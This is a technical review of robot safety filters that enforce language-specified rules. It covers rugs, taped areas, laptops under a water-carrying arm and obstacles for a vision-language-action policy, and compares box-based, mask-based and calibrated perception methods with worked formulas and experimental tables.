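Santos and colleagues used four versions of the robot to test whether a planner that knows where the rug is would drive around it without a filter. Two versions used only the obstacles that the mapping software measured, and two also used the regions from OWLv2. In each pair, one version had the reachability filter and the other had only the planner. The planner samples many possible paths and heavily penalizes any that enter an obstacle. The rules, given at the start, were "Avoid the free weights area" and "Don't drive over the rug".

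| Robot | Gym: kept to all constraints | Gym: cost to goal | Hallway: kept to all constraints | Hallway: cost to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, measured obstacles | No | 1.83 | No | 3.39 |
| Planner and filter, measured obstacles | No | 1.95 | No | 3.40 |
| Planner, measured and spoken obstacles | No | Collision | No | 3.19 |
| Planner and filter, measured and spoken obstacles | Yes | 2.10 | Yes | 4.06 |

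The cost to goal is based on the robot's distance from its goal, averaged over the run, so lower is better. Both robots without OWLv2 drove through the forbidden area. The filter made no difference because the area was not in its failure set.

In the gym, the planner with OWLv2's regions found no feasible way around and collided. In the hallway, it slowed down, found no alternative, and then drove over the rug toward the goal. This planner treated the rug as a large penalty, so it could still cross the rug when every other option looked worse. The filter, which did not weigh the rug against the goal, obeyed both rules. Its cost was 8% higher in the gym and 19% higher in the hallway than that of the filtered robot that ignored the spoken rule.

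The filter was in control 24% of the time in the gym and 62% in the hallway. The results come from two rooms with a fixed start and goal, and each entry in the table is only a yes or no, so they don't give a failure rate.

### Rules that arrive late

People often think of a rule only when they see the robot heading for something. Santos and colleagues repeated the gym test but gave the command "Avoid the floor mat and weights" 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run. Updating the reachability values took 3 seconds, during which a robot can travel 3 m at the highest simulated speed or 30 cm at the lowest.

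With the filter, the robot avoided the mat when the command came at 6 or 9 seconds. With the planner alone, it failed when the command came at 9 seconds because it slowed down but could not turn sharply enough in the narrow passage. When the command came at 12 seconds, the robot could not fully avoid the mat even with the filter.

The filter is still useful in that case because the safe action exists for every state, including those inside the failure set, where it takes the robot out as fast as possible. The robot in this simulation could not stop, so it had to drive out forward. The real robot in the next test could stop, and for a slow machine on a flat floor, halting until the update finishes would be a simple way to deal with a late command.

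Because of the cutoff, the 3-second update time matters even when the user speaks early. If a robot drives toward the rug at 1 m/s and the software ignores everything beyond 2 m, the robot reaches the rug's edge one second before the filter finishes its first update that includes the rug.

### Caution tape

The team also tested a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera, after telling it at the start to "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". Using only measured obstacles, the robot cut through the taped area and reached the goal in 17.6 seconds. With OWLv2's regions, it planned around the area but hit a physical obstacle. Adding the filter let it avoid both and arrive in 26.2 seconds, which was 48% longer than the route through the tape took.

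A box's loose fit may have helped here. The rule keeps the robot off the floor inside the tape, and a box around the tape covers much of that floor, while an exact mask of the tape would mark only a thin strip. Ravichandran and colleagues' system infers barriers from the scene, so a robot using it would not have needed the instruction.

The team also showed the robot avoiding a coffee spill, dog toys and laundry, but gave no measurements. They reported one outcome per method for the tape trial, as they did for the simulations.

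### Replacing boxes with masks

Feng and colleagues aimed to handle more kinds of rules and to mark less of the floor as off-limits. As the opening section described, GPT-4o reliably turned their rules into a five-field form, so most of the remaining difficulty is in finding and outlining the object.

They combine two vision models for this. CLIPSeg takes the object's name and returns a mask, but a rough one with blurry edges. Mask2Former does panoptic segmentation, which means that it divides the whole image into regions with accurate edges. Feng and colleagues use it for the edges only and leave the naming to CLIPSeg. If $R_k$ is one of Mask2Former's regions and $M$ is the CLIPSeg mask for "rug", the software keeps the region only if

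$$\frac{|R_k \cap M|}{|R_k \cup M|} > \text{threshold}.$$

Suppose the rug covers 10,000 pixels and the CLIPSeg mask covers all of it plus 6,000 pixels of floor. The overlap for the rug's region is 10,000 / 16,000, or 0.63. If that passes the threshold, the software keeps the rug's exact outline and drops the floor pixels, which a box would have kept.

The comparison can also discard too much. If a table leg splits the same rug into two equal regions, each scores only 5,000 / 16,000, or 0.31, and a threshold of 0.5 would delete the whole rug. If a rule covers six equally large chairs, each chair scores only one sixth, even against a perfect CLIPSeg mask of all six. These failures follow from the formula, but Feng and colleagues do not report them. Their robot kept its distance from chairs in simulation, so they presumably set the threshold low or compared the chairs one at a time.

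The software then flattens the mapped points into a floor plan $\mathcal{O}_i$ for each rule $i$. This step also handles "beneath", because a tabletop 70 cm above the floor becomes a filled rectangle that the robot has to stay out of. As a result, "don't go under the desk" and "avoid the desk" mark the same cells.

### Formulas for distance, speed and caution

The rug's failure set in the opening section depends on a distance and a buffer. To cover other rules as well, Feng and colleagues replace the distance with a function $l_i(x)$ that measures how comfortably the robot satisfies rule $i$, and keep a buffer $b_i$:

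$$\mathcal{F}^i = \{\,x : l_i(x) - b_i \le 0\,\}.$$

For keep-out rules, including "beneath" rules and rules with a margin, $l_i$ is still the signed distance to the marked cells, written $\mathrm{SDF}(x; \mathcal{O}_i)$.

For speed rules it is the amount by which the robot is under its limits for speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$, whichever is smaller:

$$l_i(x) = \min\big(v^i_{\max} - v,\;\; \omega^i_{\max} - \omega\big).$$

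This expression does not mention position, so by itself it limits the robot's speed everywhere. A rule such as "be extra careful near stairs" needs both parts:

$$l_i(x) = \max\Big(\mathrm{SDF}(x; \mathcal{O}_i),\;\; \min\big(v^i_{\max} - v,\; \omega^i_{\max} - \omega\big)\Big).$$

Because of the maximum, the robot fails only if it is both too close and too fast. It may drive fast when it is far from the stairs, or slowly beside them.

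This last formula is awkward because it subtracts the same buffer from a distance in metres and a speed margin in metres per second. Suppose the rule sets a buffer of 0.5 and a top speed of 0.3 m/s. Within half a metre of the stairs, the speed margin is at most 0.3, even when the robot stands still, so it is always less than the buffer. Taken literally, the formula bars the robot from an area where it was only supposed to slow down. The robot would still be safe, but it might not get past the stairs.

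Feng and colleagues also changed the filter. At each step it looks for the commands with the best worst-case margin over a short horizon of $H$ steps:

$$V^{\text{safe}} = \max_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\;\min_{k = 0,\dots,H}\; l(x_k),$$

where $l$ is the smallest margin over all the rules and obstacles. This resembles the reachability value, but it leaves out disturbances and looks only a little way ahead. The software also doesn't solve it exactly. It samples 50 command sequences at a time and refines the best one over two rounds.

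In return, the filter needs only 2 to 10 milliseconds per step, and a new region takes effect immediately instead of after a 3-second update. Feng and colleagues don't formally guarantee that a safe command will always exist later, but they argue that a short horizon is enough because the robot can brake. Braking at 3 m/s² from its simulated top speed of 1.5 m/s, it stops within 38 cm.

### Results by kind of rule

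The simulated tests covered 22 rules in homes, gardens and other settings, with five 35-second runs per rule. Feng and colleagues compared their system with a filter that only prevented collisions, and with the OWLv2 box method of Santos and colleagues. The box method cannot express speeds or margins, so they included it in only two groups of tests. The run counts below are calculated from the five runs per rule.

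| Kind of rule | Runs | Rule kept: masks | Rule kept: boxes | Rule kept: collision filter | Blocked by oversized region: masks | Blocked by oversized region: boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out ("avoid rugs") | 20 | 100% | 70% | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| Beneath ("avoid going beneath the table") | 25 | 100% | 96% | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Margin ("0.25 m from cars") | 10 | 100% | – | 0% | 10% | – |
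| Speed ("slowly on the carpet") | 30 | 93% | – | 17% | 3% | – |
| Several at once | 15 | 93% | – | 33% | 13% | – |
| Vague ("be extra careful near stairs") | 10 | 100% | – | 0% | 20% | – |

With boxes, 9 of the 20 keep-out runs timed out because the forbidden region blocked the way to the goal, compared with 1 with masks. In one scene, the box method marked so much of the area around a tree as forbidden that it closed the safe passages beside it.

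The box method also broke the keep-out rule in 6 of 20 runs, even though it marked oversized regions. A large box in one frame does not keep the robot off a rug that OWLv2 misses or detects late. The robot can therefore be blocked in one run and drive over the rug in the next, and making the boxes bigger would fix neither problem.

Boxes did much better on "beneath" rules, and the robot obeyed them in 24 of 25 runs. Feng and colleagues call this inadvertent. A box around a table includes the gap between its legs, so projecting the box onto the floor covers that gap. The method does not represent "beneath", but for these objects the extra area happened to be the area the rule covers. The overall success rate was 80% with boxes, 92% with masks and 52% with the collision filter.

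With vague rules, the mask system never broke a rule but reached the goal in only 60% of runs. In 20% of runs an oversized region blocked the robot, and in another 20% the filter kept overriding the planner although a path existed. One of these vague rules, "Fruits can fall from the trees", names no action, so the language model had to infer that the robot should keep clear. The success rate was 73% for several rules at once, 80% for margin rules and 90% for speed rules.

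The same pattern appeared in the standing-desk trial, which tested a real TurtleBot 2 with only one desk in one office. The box method marked so much floor that the robot timed out. With masks, the robot went around the desk and reached its goal, although reflective monitors interfered with the depth camera and the position estimate drifted.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Nine blocked runs against one is a large difference, and the office trial found a difference in the same direction, but the exact rates are much less certain. Even if all 20 keep-out runs were independent, 20 successes would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level. The runs are not really independent, because five runs of "avoid rugs" take place in the same house with the same rug. A detector that recognises that rug once will probably do so again, so the evidence is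 closer to four independent tests than to 20.

The simulator also made perception easier by supplying noise-free depth and lidar readings and the robot's exact position. The runs therefore did not include the misplaced regions that sensor and position errors cause. The robot received every rule at the start of the run, so the experiments did not test late commands, which had caused problems for the earlier system.

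The box method was also a rebuilt version. Feng and colleagues kept OWLv2 but replaced the reachability filter with their own so that both methods would use the same one. This is reasonable for comparing boxes with masks, but the 45% is not a result for the original system. A different distance cutoff or confidence threshold could also change it. Somil Bansal co-wrote both studies and presumably had no wish to make the earlier one look bad.

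### A mask that turns back into a box

A precise mask is useful only if the later steps preserve it. *NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that follows rules such as "avoid the grass", "keep to the right side of the road" and "walk slowly near the car". The robot obtains masks from a text query and selects the lidar points that fall inside each mask. Its lidar scans in three dimensions and is tilted down by 20 degrees, so it also measures flat things on the ground.

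The software then replaces the points with the smallest rectangle that contains them and is aligned with the map's axes. This adds little area if the lawn runs parallel to those axes. But a strip of grass 4 m long and 1 m wide that runs at 45° to them covers 4 m², while its rectangle covers 12.5 m². A path alongside the grass may well lie inside that rectangle, so this step can add back the excess area that the mask had removed.

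Huo and colleagues build each object from a sliding window of recent frames, so a false detection eventually disappears. It would remain in the union that Santos and colleagues use. However, a real lawn can also disappear from the sliding window once it has been out of view for long enough.

In simulation the robot succeeded in 90% of runs that required it to avoid a region, compared with 60% and 40% for two earlier systems. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal while respecting all the constraints. But only 87% of the distance it drove was consistent with the rules. If 90% of runs had complied along their whole length, average compliance would have been at least 90%, so the two measures must apply different standards.

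### Calibrating the labels

Better outlines don't help when the label is wrong. Santos and colleagues ended by calling for the vision model to be calibrated, so that its confidence matches how often it is right. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a map that stores an image embedding in each cell. It gives different objects different clearances, such as a lot of space for a person and hardly any for a sofa. These clearances come from a cloud-hosted model or a human checker rather than a spoken rule.

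Instead of the single best label, each cell $j$ gets every known label whose text embedding is close enough to the cell's image embedding $\mathbf{v}_j$:

$$C_j = \{\, l : s(\mathbf{v}_j, \psi(l)) \le Q_t \,\}.$$

Here $\psi(l)$ is the text embedding of label $l$, $s$ measures how far apart the two embeddings are, and $Q_t$ is a threshold. The robot then keeps the largest clearance that any label in the set requires. If a cell could be a sofa or a bathtub, it gets the bathtub's clearance.

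The threshold adjusts automatically during the run. After a delay, the checker supplies the true labels for the cells that were near the robot. If any of those labels lay beyond the threshold, the sets grow, and if none did, they shrink slightly. Over a long run, this keeps the share of sets that contain the true label near a chosen target, as long as that label is on the robot's list. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, the best single label was right 58% of the time, while the sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, against a target of 90%.

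Wang and colleagues then measured what this did to navigation, in 2,195 simulated runs that ended as soon as the robot came too close to something:

| Method | Reached all targets | Came too close |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 11.3% | 25.5% |
| Best single label | 18.4% | 13.1% |
| Same wide clearance for everything | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| Calibrated label sets | 13.8% | 9.8% |

Using calibrated sets of labels instead of the single best label prevented about 72 violations, but about 101 fewer runs succeeded. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the robot would have come too close to. Giving every object the widest clearance was slightly safer still, but it blocked more routes, as oversized boxes did.

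Wang and colleagues apply the clearances only around cells that the depth map marks as occupied. If the depth map marks a flat rug as free floor, the rug gets no clearance, no matter how well the system calibrates its label.

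## Keeping a robot arm's load away from laptops and fragile objects

A rule about water and laptops applies only while the robot is carrying water, unlike a rule about a rug, which applies whenever the robot is near the rug. The water rule keeps the robot out of the empty space above the laptop. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a safety filter for a robot arm to handle such pairs of objects. A language model works out which pairings are dangerous, so the user doesn't have to state each rule. The filter then turns the model's answers into limits on the arm's position, tilt and speed.

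### Naming the objects on the table

The system first maps the table using 50 to 200 images with depth readings. Segment Anything, a predecessor of SAM 3, divides each image into unlabeled masks, and CLIP computes an embedding for each mask. The system then merges masks from different views that agree in position and embedding, which gives each object one 3D point cloud and one embedding. It labels each object with the closest word from a fixed list instead of searching for "laptop" with a text query.

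Such a list can lack a word the robot needs. ScanNet's benchmark for labelling 3D scans has about 200 categories, which include "laptop", "cup" and "candle" but not "balloon". With that list, a balloon would get another label, perhaps "ball", and a language model would probably not tell the robot to keep a lit candle away from a ball. Brunke and colleagues put balloons in one of their test scenes, but they don't report how accurate the labels were or mention correcting any by hand. They describe overriding only one setting, the level of caution in one demonstration.

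As in VLMaps, every object gets a word from the list, even if the match is poor. A laptop therefore can't be missing from the map because it scored just below a threshold, but it can get the wrong label. If it is labeled "tray", the arm still won't hit it, because the collision constraints use only the point cloud, but the arm may carry water over the laptop.

### From a pair of objects to a rule

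GPT-4o receives a description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one object on the table. It then determines whether holding the gripped object above, under or around the other would be unsafe, whether the arm should take extra care nearby, and whether the arm may rotate its load. For a cup of water and a laptop, it determines that holding the cup above the laptop is unsafe, that the arm should be cautious near the laptop, and that the cup should not rotate.

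Brunke and colleagues tested these answers against a set of more than 50 correct constraints. When they asked GPT-4o about one pair at a time instead of requesting the whole list at once, it missed fewer of the correct constraints, and a larger share of those it proposed were correct. Both kinds of error matter, because a missed constraint leaves the arm free to carry water over the laptop, while needless constraints restrict its movement and could leave it no route on a crowded table.

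### "Not above the laptop" as a formula

The CBF needs a smooth function that is negative in the forbidden space and positive outside it. Brunke and colleagues copy the laptop's point cloud, lift the copy beyond the robot's reach, and fit one tall shape around both. The shape is a superquadric, a box with adjustable rounding. With $x$, $y$ and $z$ measured from its centre,

$$g = \left(\left|\frac{x}{a_x}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2} + \left|\frac{y}{a_y}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2}\right)^{\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1} + \left|\frac{z}{a_z}\right|^{2/\epsilon_1}, \qquad h = g - 1.$$

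The numbers $a_x$, $a_y$ and $a_z$ are half the width, depth and height, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the rounding. Inside the shape, $g$ is less than 1, so the rule is $h \ge 0$.

Suppose the column over a laptop is 40 cm wide, 30 cm deep and 2 m tall, and both rounding numbers are 0.5. The formula becomes

$$h = \left(\frac{x}{0.20}\right)^4 + \left(\frac{y}{0.15}\right)^4 + z^4 - 1.$$

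A gripper carries a cup of water half a metre above the table, so $z = -0.5$, and approaches the middle of the laptop's side, so $y = 0$. At 10 cm from the edge, $x$ is 0.30 and $h$ is 4.1; at 2 cm, $h$ is 0.5. Over the keyboard, at $x = 0.10$, $h$ would be $-0.9$, but the filter keeps the arm from getting there.

Extra caution lowers the speed at which the arm may approach an object. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used $\alpha(h) = h^2$ for normal motion and a quarter of that for cautious motion. In the laptop example, with times in seconds, the normal setting allows 25 cm/s toward the laptop at 10 cm from the edge and 1 cm/s at 2 cm. The cautious setting lowers these limits to 6 cm/s and 0.3 cm/s.

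The formula checks a single point on the gripper. If that point stops at the column's boundary, a cup 8 cm wide still extends 4 cm over the laptop. Enlarging the column by the cup's radius would fix this, and the system already requires the held object's shape to be known. The guarantee also holds only if the arm starts outside the column. When the robot picks up a cup from the top of a closed laptop, the arm is already inside the column, so it violates the rule immediately.

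### Keeping the cup upright

The tilt rule began as a hard limit on how far the gripper could turn from its orientation at pick-up. Brunke and colleagues softened it into a cost, because too many hard limits can leave the filter with no permitted command. The filter now weighs rotation against obedience to the operator. In a simplified version with one axis, a commanded turning speed $c$ and a weight $w$, it picks the speed $\omega$ that minimizes

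$$(\omega - c)^2 + w\,\omega^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \omega = \frac{c}{1 + w}.$$

With $w = 3$, a command to tip the cup at 20 degrees per second is reduced to 5 degrees per second. On the real arm, the rotation penalty lowered the median turning speed by 75%. A second penalty pulls the gripper back toward its original orientation, but neither penalty guarantees that the cup stays level. Both resist turning the cup about its vertical axis, even though that wouldn't spill anything.

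Even a level gripper can spill water if it stops abruptly. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. A controller that accounted for the liquid's motion took 0.87 seconds to stop and kept the tilt to 5 degrees. A filter that finds no safe way forward usually stops the robot, so the properties of the load matter during stopping too.

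### Tests on a real arm

In the main experiment, a person used a keyboard to steer a Franka arm through three tabletop scenes, with the gripper either empty or holding one of four objects. The experiment covered eight combinations of scene and gripper contents, with five runs of each, for a total of 40 runs per method. The table gives the average share of time steps in which the arm broke any constraint.

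| Objects on the table | Object in the gripper | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |
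| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but not that those constraints were right, because Brunke and colleagues counted violations of the rules their own system had generated. If the laptop had been labeled a tray in the map and GPT-4o had generated no rule against holding water over a tray, the arm could have carried water over the laptop without adding to the count.

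Brunke and colleagues also had the arm move a dry sponge and then a cup of water across a table with 17 objects, some of them stacked. The controller underneath the filter did not account for safety. The arm passed over the laptop and turned freely when carrying the sponge, but went slowly around the laptop when carrying the cup. They add on their project page that the rules stopped applying once the arm had put the cup down.

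The version published in 2025 includes trials in a real kitchen with diffusion policies, which are learned controllers that start with a random motion and gradually remove the noise from it. Tsai and colleagues report that the filter kept a metal cup out of the microwave and a spray can off the stove.

### Wet sponges and empty cups

The rules in these trials depend on an object's state and material as well as its kind. An empty cup can't drip on a laptop the way a wet sponge can. A metal cup is dangerous in a microwave, though many ceramic cups are fine. A list of object categories like ScanNet's includes "cup" but has no entries for full, metal or fragile cups, or for sponges.

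The experiments avoided this problem for the object in the gripper because the prompt already named it as a "cup of water" or a "dry sponge". GPT-4o inferred the danger from that description, so the system never had to detect from camera images that the cup contained water.

The robot's own map label would be "cup" for both full and empty cups, but the rule covers only full ones. Even a perfect cup detector couldn't fix this category mismatch. The designers could treat every cup as full, which would protect the laptop but send the arm on needless detours with empty cups. Treating every sponge as wet would likewise rule out the short route in the sponge trial. If they instead assumed that cups were empty and sponges dry, the arm could carry a full cup over the keyboard.

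The property can also change while the name stays the same. If a robot picks up an empty cup and fills it at the tap, the arm keeps following the rules for an empty cup unless something prompts a new query after the cup is full.

### Can a vision model see what the name leaves out?

A vision-language model could detect from a camera image whether the cup is full. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tested this kind of judgment with multiple-choice questions about objects in photographs, some from the web and others from a humanoid robot's cameras. When asked what a container held, the best model scored 35% on the web images and 77% on the robot's. When asked whether something was sealed, GPT-4.1 scored 91% on the web images but 44% on the robot's. The best scores for hardness were 44% on the web images and 64% on the robot's.

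These numbers probably understate what the models could recognise. The best score for colour on the web images was only 36%, and one model scored zero on all six reported properties in the robot's images. That looks more like a problem with the questions or the answer format than with vision. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Gundawar and colleagues mention material and fragility as information a robot should have, but neither is among the 12 properties they list as annotated.

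Newer models still fail when the property isn't visible. In *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) filmed five people handling everyday objects and asked models to compare pairs of clips, for instance to say which of two bottles held more liquid. The answer was visible in some clips, as with a transparent bottle, and hidden in others, as with an opaque one. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 66.4% on the visible comparisons and 49.8% on the hidden ones, where guessing gives 50%. On the tasks that had both versions, the gap was wider, at 66.4% against 45.9%.

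When comparing hidden properties, three of the four models picked the second clip 71 to 82% of the time, although the right answers were split evenly between the two clips. If a robot used such a model to judge whether an opaque bottle was full, the order of the images might decide the answer.

The people in the videos wore a pressure-sensing glove, and when Zeng and colleagues added a text summary of its readings to the prompt, accuracy on the hidden comparisons rose to 62.9%. But a rule about a full cup requires a judgment about one cup, and on questions about a single clip, the same readings raised the average only from 50.2% to 51.1%. A pressure reading can show which of two balls is firmer without showing whether either is firm. The robot also has to pick the bottle up before it can use touch to judge whether the rule for a full one applies.

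A different sensor can help determine how much liquid is in a sealed container before the arm picks it up. In *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry*, Kichler, Bagon and Sheinin (2025) measure tiny vibrations on a container's surface from a distance, and a trained model uses them to infer the container's type and liquid level. After training on five cans from a six-pack, the model also worked on the sixth. Ordinary sound in the room can cause the vibrations, so nobody has to touch the can.

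Fragility is harder to test because it depends on what the robot does. *Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose a grip force from one photograph. For an opened box of crackers, a model chose 2.75 times the force needed, and the gripper crushed the box. The models did well on light fragile items but worse on fragile items over 100 g.

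According to Shang and colleagues, most of the excess force arose because the models underestimated the friction of the gripper's soft fingers. A model can therefore recognise a fragile object and still damage it. When the researchers also gave the models the most similar earlier grasps and the force each had needed, the share of appropriate forces on 30 new objects rose from 63% to 87%.

Some planners still take these properties as given. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) presents a planner that considers what would happen if the robot dropped its load. The planner assumes complete knowledge of each object's material and vulnerability, and estimating them with a vision-language model is left to future work.

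### The lamp tied to the pitcher

A rule can also depend on how two objects are connected. Tsai and colleagues imagine a household robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, as its rule requires, but as the lamp moves, the cord tightens and drags the pitcher off the table.

A filter like the one Brunke and colleagues built could have every label right and still allow this. Let $d$ be the distance between the lamp and the pitcher. A 10 cm clearance rule gives the margin $h = d - 0.1$, which grows as the lamp moves away. If 60 cm of cord connects the two, the rule that protects the pitcher has the margin

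$$h = 0.6 - d,$$

which shrinks as the lamp moves away. The filter would be guarding against the wrong direction of motion. Its prompts ask about "above", "under" and "around", and none of these tells the arm to stay within the cord's reach.

Tsai and colleagues distinguish two ways the robot can fail here. It may not detect that the cord is around the handle, which is a grounding failure. Or it may detect this and still pull the pitcher over, because it mispredicts the effect, derives the wrong constraint or doesn't enforce the right one. For example, it might wrongly predict that the pitcher is too heavy for the cord to move. A better view of the cord could fix the grounding failure but not that wrong prediction.

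As a thought experiment, Tsai and colleagues propose a test that keeps the request, the lamp and the pitcher the same and changes only the path of the cord. They would record whether the robot's constraint changes and whether the pitcher moves. If the constraint changes and the pitcher still falls, the robot probably detected the cord and failed at a later step. If the constraint stays the same, the robot most likely missed the cord, though it may have detected it without inferring why it mattered. No one has yet run this test on a robot.

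When the robot can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, they recommend treating the connection as unknown instead of assuming it is absent. The robot should look from another side or ask the user before it moves the lamp. The same policy would work for an opaque cup, but the robot would ask more questions and take more detours.

Changing the viewpoint can change a model's answer. Gundawar and colleagues showed models simulated scenes in which the block to pick up was supporting another block. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly in 90% of scenes from the front, 60% from the side and 30% from the agent's viewpoint, with ten scenes for each view. When the task was to pick an object out of an unstable stack, most models scored 20% or less from every angle. A second view of the lamp might therefore reveal the cord, but if the two views led to different answers, the robot would need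 a way to choose between them.

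## AEGIS: a detector-based safety layer on a vision-language-action policy

In the experiments by Brunke and colleagues, a person steered the arm from a keyboard and a filter corrected the commands. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions, can take the person's place. It learns from demonstrations, which may never have included an obstacle such as a wine bottle between the gripper and the bowl. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety filter to such a policy without retraining it.

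AEGIS has to distinguish between objects because the robot must touch some of them, such as the bowl, and avoid others. A vision-language model, rather than the user, picks the object the arm is most likely to hit. A text-queried detector then finds that object, and a CBF filter keeps the gripper clear of it.

### Naming and finding one obstacle

The vision-language model (GLM-4.5V in the tests) receives one camera image and the task instruction, for example to move the black bowl from the stove to the plate. The model is prompted to name the single object most likely to obstruct the arm, including its colour and type, and to take the name from a supplied list where it can. The list makes odd names less likely, but nobody has written one for an ordinary kitchen.

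Grounding DINO takes the name as its query and returns several boxes with confidence scores. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest score. As Hu and colleagues describe this step, it compares the boxes only with each other, so AEGIS keeps the best one even if all of them are poor matches.

A confidence threshold drops faintly detected objects from the robot's map, but keeping the best box regardless of its score can put the wrong object on the map. Suppose the model names a white milk carton as the object to avoid, and a basket hides most of it. The best remaining match might be the orange juice carton that the robot is supposed to pick up. The filter would then keep the gripper away from the juice and leave the milk unprotected. If the detector had found no box, the robot could at least have stopped and asked.

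### From a box to an ellipsoid

Two depth cameras, one in front of the scene and one behind it, turn the pixels inside the box into 3D points. To clean these points, the software first drops those outside the workspace, then discards the 20% farthest from the centre of those that remain, and finally keeps only the largest cluster.

The 20% rule removes stray background points, but it also removes the ends of long objects. Take a thin rod 30 cm long, with points spread evenly along it. The points farthest from the centre are the ones near the tips, so the rule keeps only those within

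$$0.8 \times 15\ \text{cm} = 12\ \text{cm}$$

of the middle. The rod loses 3 cm at each end.

AEGIS next fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points, which can restore some of the lost length. The smallest ellipsoid around a cylinder is $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as the cylinder, so 24 cm of a rod with visible thickness gives an ellipsoid about 42 cm long, which covers most of each tip. But if the rod is so thin that the cameras record a single line of points, the ellipsoid ends where the points end and leaves the tips unprotected.

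The clustering step could cause a different error. A box around a rod lying diagonally across a table contains mostly table. If the workspace limits don't remove the tabletop, the largest cluster may be the table, and the software would discard the rod.

### Correcting the policy's action

AEGIS also models the end effector, the gripper assembly at the end of the arm, as an ellipsoid. Its half-axes are 6, 12 and 11 cm. To check that the two ellipsoids don't touch, the filter looks for a plane that separates them. Let $c_r$ and $c_o$ be the centres of the gripper's ellipsoid and the obstacle's, $A_r$ and $A_o$ the matrices that describe their size and orientation, and $n$ a direction of length 1 pointing from the gripper toward the obstacle. In a notation equivalent to the one Hu and colleagues use, the margin is

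$$h = n\cdot(c_o - c_r) - \|A_r n\| - \|A_o n\|.$$

The value $h$ is the distance between the ellipsoids' centres along $n$, minus how far each ellipsoid extends in that direction. If $h$ is positive, a plane fits between the ellipsoids. The filter adjusts $n$ during the motion to keep a good separating plane.

For example, if the centres are 30 cm apart along the gripper's 12 cm half-axis and the obstacle extends 5 cm toward the gripper, $h$ is 13 cm. The filter applies the CBF condition from the opening section with $\alpha(h) = 10h$, so the gripper may approach at up to 1.3 m/s at that distance. The limit falls to 0.2 m/s at 2 cm, so an arm approaching at 0.2 m/s doesn't have to slow down until the last 2 cm.

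With the thin rod, the filter would still measure 3 cm of free space when the gripper's ellipsoid reached the real tip, and it would not have slowed an arm moving at 0.2 m/s. The ellipsoid is somewhat larger than the gripper, which leaves a little room for such errors, but AEGIS has no separate buffer for uncertainty in the obstacle's shape.

The filter changes the arm's translation and rotation as little as it can and does not change the command to open or close the gripper. It takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle. The vision-language model is much slower, so systems of this kind run it only at the start of a task. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Model Already Knows* that the obstacle's estimated position therefore becomes outdated as soon as something moves.

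### What Theorem 1 assumes

Hu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the filter keeps the end effector from colliding with the obstacle if the safety assessment is accurate and the representation of the obstacle is complete. In practice, these premises about perception require the vision-language model to identify the right object, Grounding DINO to put the box around it, and the ellipsoid to contain all of it. The gripper also has to start clear of the ellipsoid. The CBF condition then keeps $h$ from falling below zero, so a plane always separates the two shapes.

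The theorem assumes that perception is correct. It doesn't bound the chance of a collision if the assessment is right only 95% of the time, or if the ellipsoid covers only 95% of the object. It also covers only the end effector, so the forearm can hit the obstacle even when the theorem holds.

Hu and colleagues plot $h$ during a run and show that it stays positive. This confirms that the controller works, but not that the premises hold. If the ellipsoid surrounded the juice instead of the milk, $h$ would still stay positive while the gripper knocked the milk over.

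### SafeLIBERO

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO simulation benchmark with added obstacles such as moka pots, milk cartons, wine bottles, mugs and books. It has four suites of four tasks. The Spatial suite varies where objects are placed, the Object suite varies what the robot must pick up, the Goal suite varies what it must do, and the Long suite chains several steps together. Each task has two versions, one with an obstacle close to the target (Level I) and one with an obstacle farther away and in the arm's path (Level II). Each of the 32 resulting scenarios has 50 randomized episodes, for a total of 1,600.

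The collision test in the benchmark's documentation, *SafeLIBERO* (THURCSCT), tracks one active obstacle per episode and flags a collision once its position has changed by more than 1 mm. This threshold is strict, but the test does not detect collisions with other objects on the table.

Hu and colleagues added AEGIS to $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used VLA policy. They tested it with translation only, since most of the tasks involve grasping from above, and again with full motion, which includes rotation. Each cell of the table gives the results for the policy alone, then with AEGIS.

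| Suite | Collision-free, translation only | Task completed, translation only | Collision-free, full motion | Task completed, full motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% → 75.5% | 59.8% → 73.3% | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% |
| Goal | 23.8% → 81.5% | 54.3% → 75.3% | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% |
| Object | 23.0% → 74.8% | 53.8% → 80.3% | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% |
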